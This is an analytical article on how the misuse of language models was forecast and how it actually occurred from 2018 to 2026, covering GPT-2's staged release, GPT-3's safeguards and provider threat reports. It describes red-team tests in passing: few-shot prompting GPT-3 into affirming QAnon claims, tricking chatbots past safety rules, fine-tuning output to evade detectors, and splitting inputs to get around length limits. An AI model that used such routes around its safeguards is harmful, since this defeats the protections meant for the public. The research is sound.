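# Predicted and observed misuse of language models, 2018 to 2026

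## Misuse, threat models and the kinds of evidence

A language model is a program that uses patterns learned from a very large amount of text to produce new text, such as answers, translations, summaries, advertisements and computer code. Since 2018, developers and researchers have published forecasts of how people would misuse these models. Their main fear has been automated propaganda, the mass production of political falsehoods.

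OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, shared that fear and paid particular attention to influence operations, which are organised, deceptive attempts to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind them. It opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers in June 2020. Before it had seen real cases of misuse, it built its rules and detection systems for the model around the dangers it expected, including misleading political content. Its staff then caught people using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of actors whose purposes ranged well beyond disinformation.

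The forecast may have been wrong, early, or right about something that nobody could count. Telling these possibilities apart requires some agreement on what misuse is, what a forecast of it must contain, and who can observe it.

How much control a developer has over misuse depends on how people reach the model. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one piece of software sends requests to another. The model stays on the developer's computers, every request passes through them, and the developer can refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces, and anyone can download them and run the model unsupervised. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that a developer cannot recall such a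 model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, described one case in a March 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Meta had offered its LLaMA model to researchers on request early that year, and someone leaked it within about a week.

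### What counts as misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model by a person or group in a way that may cause harm. This definition is close to the one in *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google researchers of 191 cases from media reports. The use must be deliberate, but the user need not intend harm, and a failed scam still counts. The study also includes attacks on AI systems themselves, such as tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. These made up just over a tenth of the cases, and nearly all were demonstrations by researchers.

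A romance scammer who has a chatbot write affectionate messages to a stranger, in order to ask for money later, means to harm the person who reads them. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish this kind of malicious use from non-malicious misuse, in which people degrade something that others rely on because they want to save time or make money. Their examples include a science fiction magazine that was overrun by bot-written submissions. The people who sent the stories presumably wanted a fee and had nothing against the editors, who still had to sort through them. The distinction matters to developers, who can train a model to refuse to write misinformation but have no comparable way to stop a student from requesting an essay, because an honest user might make the same request.

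Harm from model error is separate from misuse. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for advice in good faith and act on a fact the model made up. Because nobody intended harm, Marchal and colleagues leave such cases out, and Bengio and colleagues classify them as malfunctions. Cases are harder to classify when people publish a model's errors, as the news site CNET did with AI-generated investment advice that was full of mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan list the episode as non-malicious misuse, since people looking for cheap copy chose to publish the advice. A collection that sorts cases by what misled the reader would count it as model error instead.

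Consultants working for a Philadelphia sheriff used generative AI to fabricate favourable news stories for her campaign website. Although the stories attacked nobody, Marchal and colleagues include them among attempts to manipulate opinion, and they treat the lack of disclosure as the source of the risk. Including the stories seems right, since invented news would mislead voters whoever wrote it. The reasoning about disclosure is less convincing for an ordinary campaign letter that makes true statements but was written by a chatbot. Politicians have long signed letters that their aides wrote, and the reader of this one is mistaken only about who wrote it. Researchers who consider undisclosed authorship a harm in itself will count such letters as misuse, and will therefore report more political misuse than researchers who do not.

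A content farm is a site or seller that publishes text in bulk to earn advertising or sales income, such as a website that sells advertising beside ten thousand machine-written recipes. If the recipes are accurate, no single one hurts anyone, but their volume buries the pages that cooks are searching for. OpenAI observed in 2022 that automated copywriting can benefit the people who produce the content while harming the information ecosystem as a whole. The recipe site is therefore a case of non-malicious misuse. A cook who has a model tidy up a dozen family recipes is not misusing it, even though the requests to the model might be identical. Marchal and colleagues found that content farming was a common strategy among profit-seekers, and they note that low-level misuse of this sort often breaks no terms of service. They add that state-sponsored actors also run content farms to flood the public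 with false or misleading material, which makes the same technique an influence operation.

### The parts of a threat model

The quality of a misuse forecast depends on its threat model, which states who might misuse a system, what they want, what the system adds and what harm follows. Threat modelling comes from computer security. In its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks AI developers for a very similar account, which it calls a "threat profile".

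In the medical spam that OpenAI encountered, for example, the actor is a seller of doubtful remedies and the aim is sales. The model supplies new advertising copy in fluent English. The harm is to buyers, who lose money and may put off proper treatment. Changing any one of these parts can change the forecast. NIST gives the example of software that finds security flaws automatically. A criminal organisation and a nation state would use it differently, so each needs its own profile.

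Most of the disagreement concerns how much a model adds to an actor's ability beyond what existing tools provide, which is usually called uplift. Demonstrating that a model can write a convincing lie shows a capability but does not establish uplift. NIST's draft explains why a capability may not produce uplift. Serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, a model may help with only some of them, and the actor may already have tools that do the job better. If one step is a bottleneck that limits what the actor can achieve, making the other steps easier changes little.

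*LLM Harms* (2025), a literature survey, cites an estimate that a language model can produce 100,000 hateful tweets for ten dollars. That figure is alarming if the cost of text was what limited propagandists, but Kapoor and Narayanan, who credit the point to Seth Lazar, think it was not. They suspect that spam, too, is limited less by the cost of text than by the tiny fraction of people who will fall for the scam. On this view, spammers even make their messages less persuasive on purpose, so that only vulnerable people reply. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they could be wrong, and they expect more danger from personalised conversation than from cheap text. Even if they are wrong about propaganda and spam, a forecast of misuse has to identify the bottleneck that the model removes.

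Published analyses of misuse have often omitted steps needed to show that a model adds risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) divides the assessment into six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without the model, describes the existing defences, shows what the model adds to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. Of seven earlier studies that the paper checked against this list, six were incomplete. The study on disinformation lacked both the existing defences and the evidence of added risk. Both omissions inflate a forecast. For example, an email filter that catches a phishing message will often catch it whether a person or a machine wrote it, so an analyst who ignores the filter will count every message as a threat. The paper notes that an incomplete study may still be correct, but such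 a study has not shown that the model makes society worse off.

### Four ways a forecast can miss

A forecast can name the wrong kind of misuse and omit what people later do, as apparently happened with the racist role-play of GPT-3's users.

A threat model can also name a misuse but misjudge how common it will be. In 2022, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not anticipated some of the misuse it encountered, and that it had anticipated other misuse but expected less of it. The company did not say which of its examples belonged to which group. Errors about frequency are hard to establish because the number of cases has to be compared with a total. For example, "hundreds of actors" would be a large share of a thousand customers but a tiny share of a million.

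A forecast can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. In March 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan observed that people had been warning of a wave of malicious use for a while, but they knew of no documented case apart from a research study. They proposed that if such reports stayed conspicuously absent in the months after the LLaMA leak, people should rethink the risk. By February 2026 OpenAI was announcing bans on accounts with links to Chinese law enforcement, on romance scammers, and on the operators of a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister, according to Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication for insurers. Someone grading the forecasts in early 2023 would have marked them false, but three years later at least some of them might be marked late instead. A forecast that gives no date avoids this error, but it is less useful and no more accurate.

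Finally, a forecast can be largely right about the misuse but wrong about its effect. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a German-language campaign whose operators used ChatGPT. Their posts attacked the United States and NATO and promoted the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany. Forecasters had described this kind of influence operation, including the machine translation of Russian propaganda. OpenAI said the campaign's overall reach was limited, but OpenAI sells the tool, and reach measures how many people a message got to rather than how many it persuaded.

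A forecast can be wrong in several of these ways at once. NIST's draft suggests that developers document how their past risk predictions compare with the actual impact of similar models where that information is accessible, but often it is not.

### Five kinds of evidence

The public record of misuse can differ greatly from a company's private record. OpenAI announced that it had stopped hundreds of actors, yet a year later Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no documented malicious case. Both statements may be true, since OpenAI had described types of misuse without publishing individual cases. Kapoor and Narayanan considered whether malicious use was going unreported, but thought it unlikely because so many non-malicious cases had come to light. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a magazine editor flooded with bot-written stories has every reason to complain in public, while a successful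 swindler has no reason to reveal the fraud. Five kinds of evidence bear on the question, and the type of misuse that appears most common depends on which kind one consults.

A provider threat report is a model developer's published description of the accounts it banned and what they were doing, and it can show what the actors asked the model for. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that ran "pig butchering" scams, in which a scammer spends a long time gaining a victim's trust before taking their money. The network often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their social media posts about golf. The scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and to make it less obvious that the writer wasn't a native speaker. Only the provider can easily connect the finished message with the request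 behind it. Certain ratios are also available only from the provider. On the scams page of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them, but outsiders cannot check this figure.

A provider also misses a lot of misuse. It can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines, and it sees only part of what they do when they combine several companies' products, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes as increasingly common among the actors OpenAI disrupted. It can also overlook misuse on its own service. The operators of AkiraBot, a program that promoted shady search-optimisation services, used an OpenAI model to write a unique message for each target and spammed about 80,000 websites. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with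 messages that bypassed filters* reports that this went unnoticed for four months, until the security firm SentinelOne told OpenAI.

Platform enforcement data are the figures that social networks, search engines and similar services publish about the accounts and posts they remove. They can show how material spread, whichever model produced it. However, a platform receives the post without the prompt, so it may know that an account was fake but not whether a person or a machine wrote its posts. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan called on social media companies to study and report how much of the misinformation on their services came from language models.

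Incident collections gather publicly reported cases, mostly from the press, so they can cover every company's models, including open-weight ones. But their coverage depends on what interests journalists. Marchal and colleagues warn that news outlets favour sensational stories and that covert operations may never surface. These collections also tend to count text together with other media. When Marchal and colleagues matched each tactic in their cases with the medium involved, they recorded 86 links to images, 78 to text, 51 to audio and 43 to video. Impersonation, the most frequent tactic, involved text in just 3 of its 56 links. Their best-known result, that 27% of reported cases aimed to influence public opinion, is therefore largely a finding about cloned voices and fake pictures, and much weaker evidence about language models.

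Victims' complaints to police, banks and consumer agencies can show who lost money and how much, which the provider and the platform may never learn. But victims seldom know whether a language model wrote the message that fooled them. Many also stay silent, and Bengio and colleagues write that embarrassment and fear of further harm discourage individuals and institutions from reporting AI-enabled fraud.

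Measurements of text samples estimate what share of a body of text, such as a month of product reviews, came from a machine. They can supply the denominator that the other kinds of evidence usually lack. The estimate depends on recognising machine-written text, which is difficult. *LLM Harms* cites Yang and Menczer's discovery of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to post propaganda automatically and evaded state-of-the-art bot detectors. This was a single network, so it gives no estimate of how common such networks are. Human readers may do no better than the detectors. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, participants mistook the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o for a person's writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. Even a perfect detector could not identify misuse from the text alone, because misuse depends on the writer's purpose and the reader's loss.

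## 2018 to 2019: The withholding of GPT-2 and the search for misuse

In early 2018, forecasters had almost no misuse to study. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that relied on AI when they wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 26-author report that grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford. They noted, however, that it may be hard to tell an AI-assisted phishing campaign from an ordinary one. Without a record of cases, they considered what AI systems could do, or might soon do, and inferred what attackers would want from them.

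Much of the report concerns drones, hacking and fake video. Its main argument about text concerns phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks people into giving up money or information. Ordinary phishing takes little effort but rarely works. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to one person, works better, but somebody has to research the target and write the message. If software did both jobs, attackers could send tailored messages in bulk, and they might not need to speak the victim's language. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tailored tweets and persuaded many people to click on a link. In politics, Brundage and colleagues expected automatically written fake news and personalised messages to voters in swing districts. They also described "denial-of-information attacks", in which bots flood a channel with so much noise that people can't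 find real information.

Brundage and colleagues looked about five years ahead and warned that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, so it is hard to call any of them wrong. The report's scope matters more for the later record, because it covered only people who aim to undermine someone else's security and so excluded non-malicious misuse. Brundage and colleagues did foresee floods of worthless text, but they expected them to come from attackers trying to bury information, not from sellers seeking advertising income.

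Another question in the report was whether researchers in sensitive areas should assess the risks of their work before publishing it, or whether that would be premature. OpenAI tried such an assessment a year later, and Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who had co-written the report, took part.

### The staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company had trained the model to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more, though it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. On subjects that were common in its training data, it wrote reasonable text about half the time.

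OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. It then discussed disinformation campaigns, which it expected to become cheaper. This threat model was thin because OpenAI had not shown that a shortage of plausible text was holding propagandists back. In *Import AI 375*, a look back at the episode, Clark (2024) concedes that the company did too few experiments to justify each misuse on the list. For example, it had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had run no tests related to impersonation.

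OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. By May it was calling the procedure "staged release", which meant gradually publishing larger versions so that people could study each one before the next appeared.

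The four versions differed in their number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The February version had 124 million, about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion. In May OpenAI released a version with 355 million, along with a large sample of text generated by all four versions to help researchers build detectors. OpenAI judged that many groups could already train a model of that size, and that the risk of misuse was substantially lower than for the full model. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with selected partners.

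The 774-million-parameter version followed in August. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times the size of the largest GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model in November. Other developers had published larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of a staged release.

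A weakness of this procedure is that each release changed the baseline for the next. Once the 774-million-parameter version was public, OpenAI only had to ask how much more the full model would help a propagandist who already had that version, rather than one with no model at all. That comparison is a fair way to judge a single release, but small increases over several releases can add up to a large one.

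### Watching for misuse

While OpenAI staggered the releases, it looked for people trying to misuse the versions already available. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sorts potential malicious actors into three tiers by skill and resources. The top tier consists of "advanced persistent threats", a computer security term for skilled, well-funded and often state-backed groups that pursue a long-term aim. In any tier, the motive might be money, politics or a wish to cause chaos.

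| Tier | Misuse considered | How OpenAI watched | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill, few resources | Offensive prompts, tampering with training data | Reading public websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation or hate campaigns | Talk of misuse, with little technical understanding |
| Moderate programming skill | Spam tools, fake news, bots for forums and social media | Reading the same kinds of forum and looking for shared code | GPT-2 bots for Reddit and Discord, but no clearly malicious tool |
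| Advanced persistent threats | Long-running, well-resourced operations | Little direct monitoring; reliance on outside experts and research partners | Several governments had experimented with language models, for purposes unknown |

Forum users discussed misusing GPT-2 after the February announcement, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage. A few people announced explicit plans, but there was no sign that they had the skill or resources to carry them out. The researchers did not publish how many forums they read or how many posts they found, so it is hard to judge how thorough the search was.

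Some discussion continued in November. Solaiman and colleagues gave the examples of spam and phishing, which they described as "high-volume/low-yield" operations. Nobody appeared to have written any code for them. OpenAI had put spam and phishing last on its list in February, and its announcement had focused on disinformation. The forum users' interest in spam was an early sign of later misuse, beginning with the dubious medical advertising that OpenAI found among GPT-3's users.

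### Credibility, extremism and detection

OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to the unreleased versions so they could test what a malicious user might achieve. Its standard agreement required partners to submit manuscripts for review 30 days before sending them to a publisher and allowed OpenAI to block publication only on safety grounds.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their early work, a person picked the best samples, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72% of readers judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

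Their later study used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

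Many readers couldn't follow the stories' logic. One noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but nobody said that the author might not be human. However, all the stories continued the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, so the scores may not hold for other subjects. The scores also measure only credibility. The study did not test whether anyone would come across such a story, share it or change their mind because of it.

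Readers' credibility ratings for GPT-2's text rose only slightly, from 6.72 to 6.91 out of 10, between the version OpenAI had released in August 2019 and the full model. OpenAI cited this small gap as a reason to release the full model. The ratings had risen more, from 6.07 to 6.72, with the August version.

A team at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested a more specialised threat. It fine-tuned GPT-2, meaning it trained the existing model further, on four small, chosen collections of texts covering white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism. The white supremacist collection contained the manifestos of mass killers, and the jihadist collection contained translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State.

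The team then had each of the four resulting models complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". It fed the last sentence of each answer back in as a new prompt, did this three times, and collected about 50 longer texts per model. Analyses of keywords and topics showed that each model had quickly picked up the vocabulary of its source. But the models also made mistakes. The white supremacist model, for example, produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one killer's manifesto had set out such arguments in order to rebut them.

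The team expected extremists to use such text to recruit and to signal to existing members, but it had not yet tested the text on readers. Extremist groups may also not have been short of propaganda, since the existing manifestos had already inspired imitators without the use of a model.

Misuse of GPT-2 would be less of a concern if machines could reliably recognise its output. OpenAI built a detector that correctly classified text from the full model about 95% of the time, in a test where half the samples were written by people and half by GPT-2. On a real platform the proportions would be very different. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, and that the detector is right 95% of the time for both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six flagged posts would have been written by people. OpenAI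 estimated in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or better. It also found that short texts were harder to classify, and that fine-tuning the model could help its output escape detection.

Without a good detector, OpenAI could not reliably search the web for GPT-2's writing. It also could not see what people did with the copies they downloaded, so its search for misuse relied largely on what people said publicly about their plans.

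### How much the silence proved

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". How far this should lower an estimate of the risk depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse if it occurred, so the same result can be reassuring about amateurs but nearly worthless for judging misuse by intelligence services. To use invented figures, if OpenAI had an 80% chance of noticing misuse by amateurs on public forums, finding none would be five times as likely without such misuse as with it, and the odds of misuse would fall to a fifth of what they had been. If the chance of noticing a state agency's misuse was only 5%, finding none would cut the odds by just a twentieth.

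Solaiman and colleagues drew much the same distinction. They concluded that threats from less skilled actors were not as immediate as they had thought, but said they could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals. They were perhaps too confident about the middle tier, which includes spammers. They treated public discussion as an early indicator of private development, but spammers have reason to keep their work secret.

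The release schedule also weakens the inference. For most of the nine months, the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2 and, from August, other groups' replicas. The full model came out with the final report, so the monitoring provided little evidence of how people would use it.

GPT-2 was also hard to use. Running and adapting it took some knowledge of machine learning, and producing convincing template messages required close human supervision. A website called Talk to Transformer let anyone try the model in a browser, but a spammer needs thousands of usable messages, and GPT-2 often took several tries to produce one. The lack of misuse may therefore have been due more to this difficulty than to a lack of interest. Solaiman and colleagues expected that somebody would eventually offer a public API for producing text in bulk, which could let people without skills use models maliciously.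 They called this a substantial threat but could not say when it would arrive. OpenAI opened its own API seven months later.

### Needless alarm or useful rehearsal

Critics called the alarm needless from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the day after the announcement that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with disapproval. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate media hype. Vanya Cohen, who had helped build a replica, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output.

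Clark came to share some of these doubts. Clark thinks all four feared misuses had happened by 2024, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less effect than OpenAI had expected. Producing low-grade content to make money, which the company had not listed, was probably the most disruptive use. Clark thinks the staff went wrong by asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, when few organisations had comparable skills and misuse spread only once the tools became simple. Clark also suspects the secrecy provoked some of the replications. By one rough estimate, the cost of training GPT-2 fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to about $250 in 2024, so nobody could have contained similar models for long.

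Other people defended the episode as practice for more dangerous systems. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, argued at the time that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how their releases could be misused. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was a useful experiment. Some developers did something similar. The Allen Institute for AI, for instance, released its Grover model in stages, although its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, questioned whether OpenAI's announcement had deserved "all the fanfare".

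The argument resumed in 2025. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power, and linked this caution to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this account, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He replied that no such belief had motivated the decision, and that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also feared that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could justify a delay. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since OpenAI sells access to its models and Brundage was defending a decision he had helped to make.

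Little evidence supports the alarm as a forecast about GPT-2 itself. Nobody has shown that withholding the model prevented any harm, and since others replicated it, withholding it probably couldn't have prevented much. The decision could still be justified as a rehearsal for later models even if GPT-2 wasn't dangerous, but only if the lessons were useful. Solaiman and colleagues were right that an easy interface would matter, but they had much less evidence for predicting what ordinary customers would do with one.

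## 2020 to 2022: What users of GPT-3 did with it

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. People with no programming skill could direct it by typing a few examples of the kind of text they wanted, and the model continued the pattern without further training. When OpenAI's researchers presented the model in May 2020, they also assessed how people might misuse it.

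### What forecasters expected

The researchers listed misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent academic essays, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and pretexting, in which a scammer invents a story to gain someone's trust. They argued that many of these activities were limited by the need for people who could write well enough, and that a model that wrote well would remove that limit.

OpenAI did not think misuse was an immediate danger. It had watched online forums since GPT-2's release and found more talk of misuse than experimentation, and no successful deployment. It also asked professional threat analysts about state-backed groups, and they had noticed no change in the operations that might benefit from language models. Nobody had convincingly shown that the models wrote better text than existing methods, and techniques for controlling what a model wrote about were still immature.

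The researchers thought that a more reliable model could change this. They imagined a disinformation bot whose posts make sense 99% of the time. If the bot writes 1,000 posts, about ten will be nonsense, but the operator doesn't know which ten, so somebody has to read them all. This argument is weaker for spam, because a spammer loses little if a few advertisements come out garbled. All of the evidence also dates from before GPT-3 had outside users.

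OpenAI opened its API the following month. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It acknowledged that it couldn't anticipate every consequence, so it began with a private beta limited to selected customers. Developers had to submit each app for review before launching it. OpenAI considered apps especially easy to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of text on any subject.

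The Middlebury team that had trained GPT-2 on extremist texts was among the first outside researchers to try GPT-3. Adapting GPT-2 had taken 10 to 12 hours of computing, and the adapted model's output always sounded like a manifesto. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) reported that GPT-3 needed only a short prompt. In one test, the researchers asked whether the anonymous figure behind QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump is secretly fighting a cabal of satanic elites, was a military intelligence official. GPT-3 answered that there was no evidence of this, but it answered yes after they showed it three questions with answers from a believer's point of view.

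GPT-3 also continued threads from Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum, writing posts by several invented members who replied to one another. It wrote antisemitic comments in Russian from English instructions, but with more grammatical mistakes than in English. McGuffie and Newhouse avoided choosing only impressive samples by taking their examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt.

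McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about unregulated copies of the model. They thought extremists would probably succeed in using a model without safeguards with little experimentation, for instance by filling forums with synthetic members to make a movement look larger than it was. There was little evidence for this. McGuffie and Newhouse took several features of online radicalisation from earlier research, such as a strong group identity, and judged that GPT-3's text could reproduce them. They did not test the text on readers, and recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe it. They acknowledged that extremists' distrust of outsiders might make synthetic text less effective.

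In May 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a broader test of GPT-3 as a propaganda writer. CSET's researchers had in mind campaigns like the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran during the 2016 US election, according to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). They did not think any existing system could replace the whole agency, so they examined what GPT-3 could do on six tasks when a skilled person wrote the prompts and edited the results.

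| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a prompt such as a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | An existing news article with a new slant | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy narratives in the style of QAnon | Easy imitation of the style; effect on followers unclear |
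| Wedging | Messages aimed at particular groups, for example by race or religion | Credible messages within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Messages about withdrawal from Afghanistan and sanctions on China | Some survey respondents changed their position |

In the most striking result, the share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. How alarming this is depends on the starting share, since a rise from 10% to 20% is also a doubling. The respondents also saw the messages as part of a survey, whereas a propagandist on a social network first has to reach people. CSET thought the best defence was to make that step harder by targeting fake accounts, instead of trying to identify who or what wrote a post.

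CSET called its results a low-end estimate of what such systems could offer, and said it was hard to know whether governments would choose to use them. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) later supported CSET's view of the model's ability, finding that GPT-3's propaganda persuaded readers nearly as well as real propaganda from Iran or Russia. This suggests that a government that already employs propagandists would gain cheaper or more plentiful text rather than more convincing text.

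### What OpenAI found

While researchers were testing how propagandists could use GPT-3, OpenAI was monitoring its customers' use of the model. It published its conclusions in a March 2022 retrospective, whose first author was Miles Brundage. OpenAI first aimed its detection tools at misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that writes code. It then had to adapt them as it stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes, including medical spam and racist role-play.

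OpenAI's earlier statements suggest which of these cases it had failed to foresee and which it had only expected to be rarer. OpenAI listed spam as a danger in 2019 and again at the API's launch, so it seems to have misjudged how prominent spam would be. Neither list included racist role-play. McGuffie and Newhouse had come close to it when they had GPT-3 imitate a neo-Nazi forum, but they expected extremists to use such text on potential recruits and did not consider people who would generate it for their own entertainment. The harm is also harder to identify when people do this, because the only reader may be the person who asked for the text.

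OpenAI admitted in the retrospective that it had at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It had also been slow to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy on the subject. It had found that academic safety tests often did not match the problems it saw in practice. Some measured only a narrow issue, such as gender bias about occupations, and some relied on multiple-choice questions although customers were using the model to write. The tests also missed kinds of output that OpenAI had found correlated with misuse, such as erotica.

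OpenAI responded by building its own classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) for erotica, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It had also broadened its written rules. When it removed the API's waiting list for developers in November 2021, it prohibited nine kinds of content, including political material (OpenAI, 2021).

### The limit on output length

OpenAI has said that it based one GPT-3 safeguard on a forecast of misuse. In some earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading texts by hand. OpenAI concluded that long texts were a likely danger from GPT-3 too, so it limited the length of text that applications could generate.

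OpenAI allowed tools that wrote about a topic of the user's choice to produce no more than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about two sentences. Developers quoted this rule in *Content Completer requirements library*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum. According to another forum discussion, *Confused with the use case guideline*, OpenAI sometimes approved tools for summarising text, but only if the input was no longer than a paragraph of 150 tokens.

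The two-sentence limit made the tool of little use to propagandists who wanted fake articles, but it did little to hinder those who wanted social media posts, many of which are that short. OpenAI had a separate ban on tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts, which it clarified in February 2021, according to the list of changes in its *Usage policies* (2023). It had therefore recognised some danger in short texts before it concluded that they might be the greater risk.

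The length limit burdened ordinary businesses, such as companies that sold tools for drafting blog posts. Developers complained that some competitors could generate whole paragraphs. An OpenAI employee replied that some applications had older approvals, some belonged to partners who were helping to revise the rules, and many used other companies' models for certain features. A developer in *Length of outputs* suggested that Copy.ai, a writing service that produced long articles and Instagram captions, also used other companies' models for certain features. If other providers had looser rules, a propagandist could have used them too. The input limit also seemed easy to get around. One developer understood from the forum's advice that OpenAI might approve an application that split a 600-token text into four requests.

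OpenAI later tested its output limits in a pilot study that let a small number of customers generate long texts, and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. In January 2022 it simplified its rules for copywriting and article-writing tools. By March it believed that the greater risk might be short content that amplifies misleading material or increases engagement with it.

The pilot is good evidence that the limit did little to prevent ordinary violations, but weaker evidence about propaganda. OpenAI chose the customers, and they knew it was watching, so they were unlikely to include many propagandists. OpenAI did not publish the number of customers or the rate of violations. The pilot also could not show that short posts were more dangerous than long articles, because it tested only the effect of allowing long ones. CSET's tests offer some support for that belief, because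 GPT-3 needed the least human help with short messages on a single theme. The revised belief was still a forecast about influence operations, which OpenAI had not said were common among its users.

### AI Dungeon

The retrospective mentions erotica only in passing, but OpenAI had dealt with a crisis over it a year earlier. AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Its developer, the Utah startup Latitude, launched it in late 2019, and it had more than a million players within about six weeks, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. The game first used an older OpenAI model and later moved to GPT-3.

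In spring 2021 a new monitoring system showed OpenAI that some AI Dungeon players were prompting the game to write sexual stories about children. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports that OpenAI asked Latitude to take immediate action. Accounts differ on who noticed the problem first. Latitude says in *OpenAI and Filters* that it became aware that players were publishing such stories and started the conversation with OpenAI. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time and co-wrote the retrospective, remembers discovering the crisis at OpenAI. His account appeared in The New York Times, and DT Next republished it as *Moral hazard*.

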